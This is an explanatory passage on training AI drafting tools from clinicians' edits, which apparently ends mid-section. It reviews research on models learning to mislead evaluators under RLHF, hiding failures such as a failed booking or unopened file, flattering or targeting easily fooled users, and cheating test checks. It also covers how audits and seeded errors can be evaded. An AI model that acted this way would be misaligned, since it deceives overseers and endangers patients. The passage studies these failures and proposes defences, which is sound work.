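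Researchers often ask clinicians whether they would send a draft as it stands. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, physicians found 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing, but judged 7% unsafe if left unedited.

A newer study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences between systems. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages at the Mayo Clinic without knowing which system had written them. They thought about 70% of drafts from two in-house systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of drafts from Epic, a major supplier of medical records software. They also rated the in-house drafts higher for overall quality, with averages of 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for Epic's.

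In this comparison, the drafts that seemed to need less editing were also more complete, so a system can reduce editing without omitting content. The in-house systems could search the patient's records before writing, which may explain the difference. The gains in correctness were smaller, and the clinicians agreed with one another least about correctness. Cao and colleagues caution that drafts that seem to need less editing may not mean less work, because someone may still have to verify the details.

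### Four faulty drafts and twenty physicians

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch faults in a 2025 simulation published in npj Digital Medicine. They recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area, who came from 13 clinical sites according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 fictitious patient messages, editing them as needed before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors:

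- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

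These figures imply that many physicians changed a faulty draft without correcting its error. For each error, at least 65% of physicians missed it and at most 45% left the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited something else. For the child with ketoacidosis, that share is at least 30%, since only five physicians flagged the problem. Under an edit-rate measure, those changes would look like review, and in a preference pair, the still-dangerous reply would be labeled the better text.

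Each error had at most a 35% chance of being detected, well below the 60% break-even value in the earlier two-draft example. That example used invented numbers, but the simulation shows that detection can be this poor even for errors that threaten a patient's life.

The results only weakly support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. The first two errors are visible in the text, while the other two mainly consist of missing an emergency. Physicians did poorly on both kinds. They missed the ketoacidosis error somewhat more often than the average error, but with 20 participants the difference is about two people.

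In a survey afterward, 95% of the physicians nonetheless called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A vendor that checked its edit rate against satisfaction surveys would have found that both looked good.

The simulation used only four errors. In practice, physicians may be more careful when a real patient is waiting, or less careful at the end of a long day. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have given outdated vaccine advice or missed the blood clot without a draft.

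### Answers that were "not completely wrong"

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question, one by writing from scratch, one by directly editing a GPT-4o draft, and one by telling the model how to revise its draft.

Doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). When they gave instructions instead, they changed 35.4%. Some of the edits were important. One draft answered no to a question about whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and a doctor corrected it to yes.

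Answers the doctors wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, while those in the direct-editing condition averaged 335. The original drafts must have averaged about 357 characters, so editing shortened them by only 6%. Cutting every draft to the length the doctors write themselves would have removed about three quarters of the text, so a tool like EditJudge would have predicted far more editing than took place.

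The doctors probably read the drafts they left unchanged. The reported times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each one, long enough to read roughly 60 words once. Direct editing took 28 seconds per answer on average, compared with 52 for writing from scratch. That saving came from the drafts they didn't change, since the ones they edited took 50 seconds.

Other doctors in the group, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the lightly edited answers higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written without AI. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 in the direct-editing condition. Doctors typing from scratch may have written too little, and GPT-4o's drafts were mostly good, so much of the high unedited share was probably justified.

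However, the doctors left in some advice they disagreed with. One said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. When a draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week, he left it in because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks. A system trained on his edits would treat one week as his advice.

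## Experiments that trained models on human approval

A reviewer who leaves a draft unedited has in effect approved it. The cases so far show that reviewers miss errors, but not whether training makes errors easier to miss. Researchers have studied that question using people's approval of whole answers instead of their edits.

### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval and then had people judge the models' answers under time limits. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores usually come from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings.

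In the first task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program was correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained to predict people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

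The two-test reward approximates a hurried programmer's judgment fairly well. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts correlated more closely with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

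| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
| False approvals, before and after | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report that false approvals of these answers rose by 24.1% on questions with the task-specific reward and 18.3% on programs. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were more than half. The chance that an evaluator withheld approval from a wrong answer, which approximates the chance of detecting the error, fell from 59% to 35% on the questions and from 70% to 52% on the programs.

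Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that uses the experiment as a case study. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing after the model was trained.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

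Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less, if at all. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### How wrong answers won approval

Before training, the question-answering model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might defend one answer and then switch to the other, or invent a quotation unrelated to its claim. After training, it argued consistently for its wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, picked out real passages that seemed to support them, and made subtler logical mistakes.

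The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer small, named functions, which made them harder to follow. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on tests, which the programs often passed. The model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

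A model trained to avoid edits is under similar pressure to remove the errors that reviewers look for first.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

### The missing passages

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models did not receive the passage as input, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing.

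The model in training did not receive most of the passage either, because the software cut it off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the general-reward version, but gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

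Wen and colleagues said the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot check long documents. But their paper does not mention this, and the human evaluators did have the passage.

Chandna and colleagues have the better argument. The model had little opportunity to earn reward by being right, so the 24-point rise is weak evidence about ordinary training. The experiment still shows that real people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after the model trains on a flawed reward.

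The programming result is better supported but also has problems. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and mainly question how large the effect is when developers use paid annotators and a sound setup.

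### Later evidence

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern even though their judge saw each problem and the full written solution. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. As training continued, the reward rose, but the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

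The model could have done better by solving more problems, since a version trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The judge was an AI, so the experiment does not show how well people would have resisted.

The researchers also trained the model to act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. This kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

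*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test of product recommendations and similar marketplace tasks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Vague wording could also help a drafting tool avoid correction, as with "tremor of the hand" in the referral letter.

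#### When training amplifies a fault

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when training makes a fault more common. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used earlier for edit cost, it is

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

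Here p is the share of answers with the fault before training. The average of exp(reward/β) is m₁ for answers with the fault, m₀ for answers without it and Z for all answers. The fault becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

This formula applies to the earlier two-draft example if the reward is the negative of the edit cost. With a detection probability of 0.2 and β = 2, m₁ is 0.368 for the false draft and m₀ is 0.050 for the clumsy one. The change is 0.25 × 0.318 / 0.209, or 38 percentage points, which matches the earlier rise from 50% to 88%.

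The factor p(1 − p) is smallest when the original model almost never has the fault. If it wrote the false draft only 1% of the time, training would raise that to about 7%, which is a much smaller change in absolute terms but still a sevenfold increase.

In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that behavior shifted in every configuration they considered. Similarly, a physician might ask for a referral letter about a left-hand tremor when the chart says the tremor is in the right hand. She might sign a draft that repeats her mistake but edit one that contradicts it.

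### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

The flawed experiment gave neither the reward model nor the model in training enough of the passage, and the corrected version gave both all of it. A drafting tool often falls between these two cases, because the model may have a transcript or years of records while the reviewer reads only the draft.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically. A person makes some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the result by its expected value under that belief. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the person assigns it. If the training method assumes that the person saw everything, it will maximize average G_obs instead of average G.

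For each outcome, they define two errors:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then compare the trained model with the truly best one and define two failures. In deceptive inflation, the trained model leads raters to overestimate its performance more on average, and it gets better ratings. In overjustification, it leads raters to underestimate its performance less, but it delivers less true value because it spends too much effort proving that it did well.

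In one example, an AI agent installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message, and a trusting user may then rate that log above one that shows the failure. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the agent produces a long, unwanted log to convince a skeptical user that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces the model the person rates highest, and the truly best model gets a lower rating, at least one of the two failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. They extend the analysis to direct preference optimization, so it also covers preference pairs based on a partial view.

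#### Two failures in a referral letter

Suppose a drafting tool searches a patient's record for family history. Sometimes it finds nothing relevant, and sometimes the file will not open. The physician cannot see which happened. The values below are invented.

A short letter that omits family history is worth 10 if there was nothing to report, but 4 if the file didn't open. Disclosing the failure in the letter raises its value to 6. When the search succeeds, the tool could list every document it checked, but this would make the letter tedious for the neurologist and reduce its value to 8.

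If the physician is 90% sure that silence means there was nothing to report, she values the short letter at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The table shows which letter she would rate higher at three levels of trust.

| Her trust in silence | Her value for the short letter | If the file didn't open | If there was nothing to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | Prefers the short letter (deceptive inflation) | Prefers the short letter |
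| 50% | 7.0 | Prefers the short letter (deceptive inflation) | Prefers the list of documents (overjustification) |
| 20% | 5.2 | Prefers the admission | Prefers the list of documents (overjustification) |

A physician rewards the tool for hiding gaps if she is trusting and for padding the letter with proof if she is suspicious, so no fixed level of trust avoids both failures. Opening the record herself would solve both problems, but that takes the time the tool was meant to save.

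Judging drafts by how much people edit them makes the first failure worse. If the draft flags the family history as missing, the physician has to look it up and replace the sentence, which adds several edits, while an unnoticed omission adds none. The bracketed placeholders in Draft One's police reports also add edits, since an officer must change every one of them. A developer who trained a model to minimize edits without exempting placeholders would reward it for leaving them out.

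Edits are better at discouraging overjustification, provided that the reviewer deletes the padding.

The theory probably understates the risk for drafting tools in one respect. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which a model directly tells the person what it did, and a draft does this. The model in the example could also falsely state that it had checked the family history.

One partial remedy is a training method that accounts for what the person judging the model could see. In three of four small test cases, this method led to the best behavior and ordinary training did not. However, it requires a good model of what the person believes, and even perfect knowledge of those beliefs sometimes leaves the person's goals ambiguous.

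### Harm aimed at the most susceptible users

Unlike paid annotators, who usually judge answers to someone else's questions, a reviewer who edits a draft is a user of the tool, and the model often has information about her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what can happen when developers train models on users' ratings.

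The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback, which became thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on the labels.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

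In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers included some "gameable" users, who rewarded the model for encouraging the behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

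Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests did not reproduce the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations, but neither worked reliably. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

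These experiments show that such targeting can emerge from ordinary feedback training, but they don't show how often it would emerge with real people. The researchers designed the situations so that harmful answers were rewarded, and some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. However, similar behavior also appeared in a second family of models, Gemma 2, including in a model with 27 billion parameters.

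#### What this implies for reviewers who rarely edit

Drafting tools can have plenty of information about their reviewers. An AI scribe may have access to the clinician's name and specialty, and a personalized tool may learn from each person's past edits. The UC Davis pilot showed that reviewers differ greatly in how much they edit. Careless reviewers will tend to have low edit rates, though a low rate doesn't prove that someone is careless.

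The earlier choice was between draft A, which is clumsy but true and gets six edits, and draft B, which is fluent but false and gets ten if the reviewer notices the error. Suppose 80% of reviewers are careful and notice the error with probability 0.9, while the rest notice it with probability 0.1. The original model writes A and B equally often, and β is again 2.

| | Before training | After training, reviewers indistinguishable | After training, reviewers distinguishable |
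|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B for careful reviewers | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Share of B for careless reviewers | 50% | 33% | 92% |
| Mean edits per draft | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Retained errors, careful reviewers | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Retained errors, careless reviewers | 45% | 30% | 83% |
| Retained errors, all reviewers | 13% | 9% | 18% |

If the model cannot tell reviewers apart, the careful ones protect everyone, because their corrections raise the average penalty for B. If it can tell them apart, edits fall further, but twice as many errors remain as with the model that cannot. An audit that relied on careful volunteers would find fewer errors than before training and miss the change.

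This example follows from the formula for training on edit cost, and Williams and colleagues did not test edits. But they expect models adapted to individual users to make the problem worse. Giving the model no information about the reviewer would remove this particular risk, but the model would learn less about each person's style.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

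The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the effects worse.

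This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about cause than a controlled study, but it involved real users of a widely used product.

Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company launched the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

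The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the company had added to training. A vendor that trained a scribe to reduce edits and then tested it by comparing edit rates would have the same problem.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavior problems even when user trials looked good.

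The quick reversal supports the argument that live users expose some kinds of reward hacking. The fault was visible in ordinary use, as were Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions. A false sentence in one signed letter, or a fault that appeared only with certain reviewers, would be much harder to detect from overall reactions.

### How an edit differs from approval

Approval applies to a whole answer, so a thumbs-down on a 200-word letter does not show whether the problem was the dose, the hand or the tone. An edit shows where the reviewer saw a problem and usually supplies a correction. The table compares the signals from a letter that names the wrong hand.

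| What the physician does | Approval | Edit cost | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the error and changes "left" to "right" | Probably disapproves | 1 | Favors "right" over "left" |
| Misses the error and changes ten words for style | Probably approves | 10 | Favors her style, with the error in both texts |
| Misses the error and changes nothing | Probably approves | 0 | None |

When a reviewer notices an error, a correction gives far more information than disapproval does. Preference pairs and imitation both use that information, but edit cost discards most of it by reducing the correction to a number.

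Rewarding a model for drafts that users edit less can be even worse than rewarding it for approval. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an answer was correct, so a clumsy answer could still earn full approval. If evaluators judged the two-draft example this way, they would always approve true draft A and would approve false draft B only when they missed the error. Any chance of detection would therefore favor A. When the reward depends on editing, B wins whenever the chance of detection is below the 60% break-even point, because users also edit A's clumsy style. The comparison is less clear for thumbs ratings, since users may give them for style, accuracy or agreement.

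Edits lose their advantage when the reviewer does not notice the error. Training a model to reduce edits therefore still rewards hiding gaps and exploiting reviewers who seldom check. Preference pairs are safer, but Lang and colleagues' result still applies when reviewers edit with only partial information. For example, if a physician deletes a true but surprising finding, the resulting pair favors leaving it out.

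Flattery probably matters less for drafts, since a referral letter is written for the neurologist rather than the physician who edits it. Drafting tools may be more exposed in other ways. Evaluators in the approval experiment had three to ten minutes and earned more for correct verdicts, while the ophthalmologists who left AI answers unchanged spent about 21 seconds on each. The physicians in the patient-message simulation missed most of the errors even though nobody had trained the model to write drafts that avoid correction.

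On the other hand, a physician may know the patient and has professional reasons to be careful. Her corrections also give the model right answers to learn from, which the models judged only on approval did not have. Wen and colleagues suggested studying whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. None of the experiments described here trained a model on edits and then measured whether reviewers missed more of its errors, so it is unknown how much that detail protects against the problem.

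## Ways to keep edit data tied to accuracy

Edits show what reviewers noticed, so finding what they missed requires other evidence, which usually takes someone's time to gather. Developers can also change how they train on edits, or design tools to write drafts that are easier to check.

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone checks a sample of signed texts against the recording, transcript or chart for remaining errors. A hospital can report the results, or a developer can use them to set a penalty in training.

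The penalty has to be large. In the earlier two-draft example, the true but clumsy draft A costs six word edits, while the fluent but false draft B averages only two because reviewers usually miss its error. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of the drafts that come back unedited and never misses an error. B comes back unedited 80% of the time, so an audit catches it in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of cases. If each retained error the auditor finds costs F word edits, B's expected cost is

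2 + 0.04F

This exceeds A's cost of 6 only when F is above 100.

| Share of unedited drafts audited | Penalty at which A and B break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 500 edits |
| 5% | 100 edits |
| 20% | 25 edits |
| 100% | 5 edits |

With a 5% audit rate, a penalty of 200 edits and β = 2 as before, training would reduce B from 50% of drafts to 12% and retained errors from 40% to about 10%. Without audits, retained errors rose to 70%.

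In theory, every row of the table deters B equally, but in practice frequent audits with mild penalties seem to work better. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a flawed reward and used stronger reward models to audit randomly chosen answers. They held the product of the audit rate and the fine constant. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with severe fines on 2% of answers, and 71.4% with mild fines on 20%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined answers dominate the training step they appear in.

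#### When random audits fail

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frequent random audits can fail. The researchers trained a model on programming problems, using a check that the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. The model cheated on about a quarter of its answers at the start of training and, without audits, on 53% by the end. When the researchers ran the real tests on a random third of the answers that passed the check, the cheating rate still ended at 46% to 56%.

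The penalty for cheating was probably too small. A passing program earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a cheating program caught by an audit earned −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, cheating earned about 1.5 on average, more than an honest failure.

A larger penalty did not reliably stop the cheating, however. In other runs, the researchers audited 40% of passing answers and set the penalty at −11.5, so the average reward for cheating was well below zero. Random audits that covered all the passing answers to a problem still failed to stop it. The training method scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem, which limits the effect of a very large penalty.

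Choosing which answers to audit worked much better. Li and colleagues started with the problems on which the fewest of the model's 16 attempts passed, because training reinforces rare successes most strongly. With the original penalty, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, with only about half as many checks. Auditing 20% of passing answers this way was enough, but 10% was too little.

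By contrast, in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, random audits were about as effective per audit as targeted ones. Sparse audits did little in both studies. A clinic normally gets one draft per patient, so it cannot copy the targeting method directly, but it could prioritize auditing unedited drafts from types of visit where most drafts need heavy correction.

#### What an audit costs and misses

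If an independent auditor needed 15 minutes to check a note against its recording, auditing 5% of the 7,545 notes in the UC Davis pilot would take about 94 hours. If 14.9% of the notes were unedited, as in the pilot's edit data, auditing 5% of the unedited notes would take about 14 hours.

Auditing only unedited drafts leaves a loophole, because changing a single word exempts a draft. A version of B with one obvious typo would average three edits and never trigger an audit, so training would favor it over A. Wang and colleagues found a possible sign of such behavior. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance. A safer plan would give every draft some chance of being audited, with a higher chance for those that reviewers barely changed.

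Audits can also miss errors. If the auditor misses half the errors in B, the break-even penalty doubles to 200 edits. An error that no auditor can find still carries no penalty, and Li and colleagues warn that a strong check with blind spots would push a model toward the errors it misses.

Omissions are particularly hard to judge because auditors may disagree about what belongs in a note. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts for emergency patients. Of the 36 notes that six physicians had written for the same patients without AI, 21 left out the same item. A penalty for every omission would therefore cover details that physicians often leave out too.

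### Planting realistic errors

A clinic can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many they catch. Suppose it plants 50 errors in a month's drafts and reviewers correct 20. This suggests they catch about 20/50 = 40% of errors. If they also corrected 12 errors that weren't planted, the drafts probably contained about 12/0.4 = 30 such errors, so reviewers missed about 18.

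With only 50 planted errors, the true detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.54, which puts the number of retained errors between about 10 and 31. Planting more errors would narrow the range but take more of the reviewers' time.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose a draft has 60 genuine errors, and reviewers catch 20% of them but 40% of the planted ones. They find 12 genuine errors and, using the 40% rate, estimate that 18 remain, when 48 do. Axon's sentences about squirrels are an extreme example of planted errors that are easy to spot.

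Airports have long used this method to test security screeners, who rarely see a real bomb or gun. Software inserts X-ray images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. Screeners there caught 88% of the planted weapons, but 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, their rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%.

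Screeners saw a flaw or unrealistic scenario in 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. Errors planted in documents also need to fit their surroundings. Changing "right hand" to "left hand" in one sentence is a poor test if the letter mentions the right hand three more times.

Planting errors can also change how people review. Airport screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, so frequently planting images of them may keep screeners alert, and they also get feedback they would otherwise lack. Planted errors could help physicians too, but the measured detection probability may not hold once the planting stops. At many airports, screeners with low scores must retrain, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a planted image rather than for weapons.

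Planting errors in medical documents to test reviewers creates a risk that some errors will remain in the signed text. If the software planted 50 errors and reviewers had a 0.4 probability of detecting each one, they would miss about 30. The software would therefore have to restore the correct wording before the text went out and show the reviewer what it had changed. The vendor should also remove planted errors from its edit data so that the model isn't trained on corrections to mistakes it didn't make.

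A simulation avoids these risks because no real patient receives the text. The study by Biro and colleagues was in effect a seeded-error test. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of its four errors, so the detection rate was 25% to 35%. If reviewers in a clinic had the same detection rate and corrected 12 genuine errors, the drafts would have contained 34 to 48 errors.

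### Comparing two reviewers

Another method, which needs no planted errors, is to have two people independently review the same drafts. The overlap between their corrections shows how many errors they probably missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

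Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If that is also her detection probability for all the other errors, her 24 finds imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors the first finds × errors the second finds) / errors both find

The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, leaving an estimated four that neither found. The first reviewer alone would have missed ten. The Chapman formula, a common variant for small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it also gives a total of about 40 errors.

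Software engineers use this method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. The experimenters had put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document so they could compare the estimates with the true number. A clinic could test its own estimates the same way by planting errors.

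The formula assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to see, so the estimate is too low. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.9 chance of finding an easy error and a 0.1 chance of finding a hard one, and that training on edits then removes most of the easy errors but doubles the number of hard ones.

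| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Actual total | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 60 | 37 | 25 |
| After training | 5 | 60 | 65 | 24 | 49 |

The estimated number of errors falls by about a third, but the actual number rises slightly and the number both reviewers miss nearly doubles. Capture-recapture is therefore least reliable for the errors that edit-based training is most likely to favor. It could help to choose reviewers with different strengths, such as a physician and a pharmacist, or to give one of them the recording.

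The estimate can also be too high. In wildlife studies, misreading an animal's genetic sample creates a "ghost" individual that researchers never catch again, which inflates the population estimate. Recording an edit made for taste as an error has the same effect. If the first reviewer reports six such edits along with her 30 real errors, the estimate rises from 40 to 48.

A second review takes a lot of time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, a second review of 100 notes would take about seven and a half hours. A clinic could review 100 notes this way a few times a year, but probably couldn't review every note.

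Capture-recapture also requires someone to match the two sets of corrections to find the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that needs only the number of defects each inspector found. But that method requires data from several inspected items, and capture-recapture should be more precise when the overlap is known.

### Changing what training rewards

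Developers can make some improvements without giving reviewers more work. The simplest is to give unedited drafts no positive credit. Removing these drafts from the data isn't always enough. If training uses the amount of editing as a raw penalty, an unedited draft already has a penalty of zero, so removing it has no effect. The developer can instead assign it the average penalty of the edited drafts, which makes it neutral.

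In the two-draft example, with A and B equally common, edited drafts average 6.7 edits. An unedited B would now count as 6.7 edits instead of zero, which raises B's expected count from 2 to 7.3 and makes A the better choice. But a flawless draft that nobody edits would also count as 6.7, so training would reward the clumsy draft A over a perfect one. The rule also fails when a serious mistake is small, because if fixing B takes only one word, B's expected count is 4.3 and training still rewards B over A.

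Combining edit data with audits would work better. Unedited drafts would count as neutral until an auditor checked them, and those without errors would then earn full credit. This rule matters less for preference pairs, because unedited drafts don't produce pairs.

#### Separating facts from taste

A developer could also penalize the model only for factual corrections and teach it style through preference pairs. Draft A would then receive no penalty, while B would still receive a penalty of two edits. With β = 2, training would lower B's share from 50% to 27% and retained errors from 40% to 22%. Any chance of detecting a factual error would make training favor the true draft.

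This depends on telling the two kinds of edit apart. Song and colleagues' discharge notes and Jeong and colleagues' hospital summaries both show how hard it can be to decide whether a detail belongs. Suppose software mislabels 22% of edits in each direction, about as often as Jeong and colleagues' labels disagreed with clinicians on a related task. A would then count for 1.3 edits and B for 1.6, and training would lower B's share only from 50% to 47%. Developers could ask reviewers to label their own edits, but that would add a click to each correction, and busy reviewers might choose whichever label came first.

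#### Limiting drift

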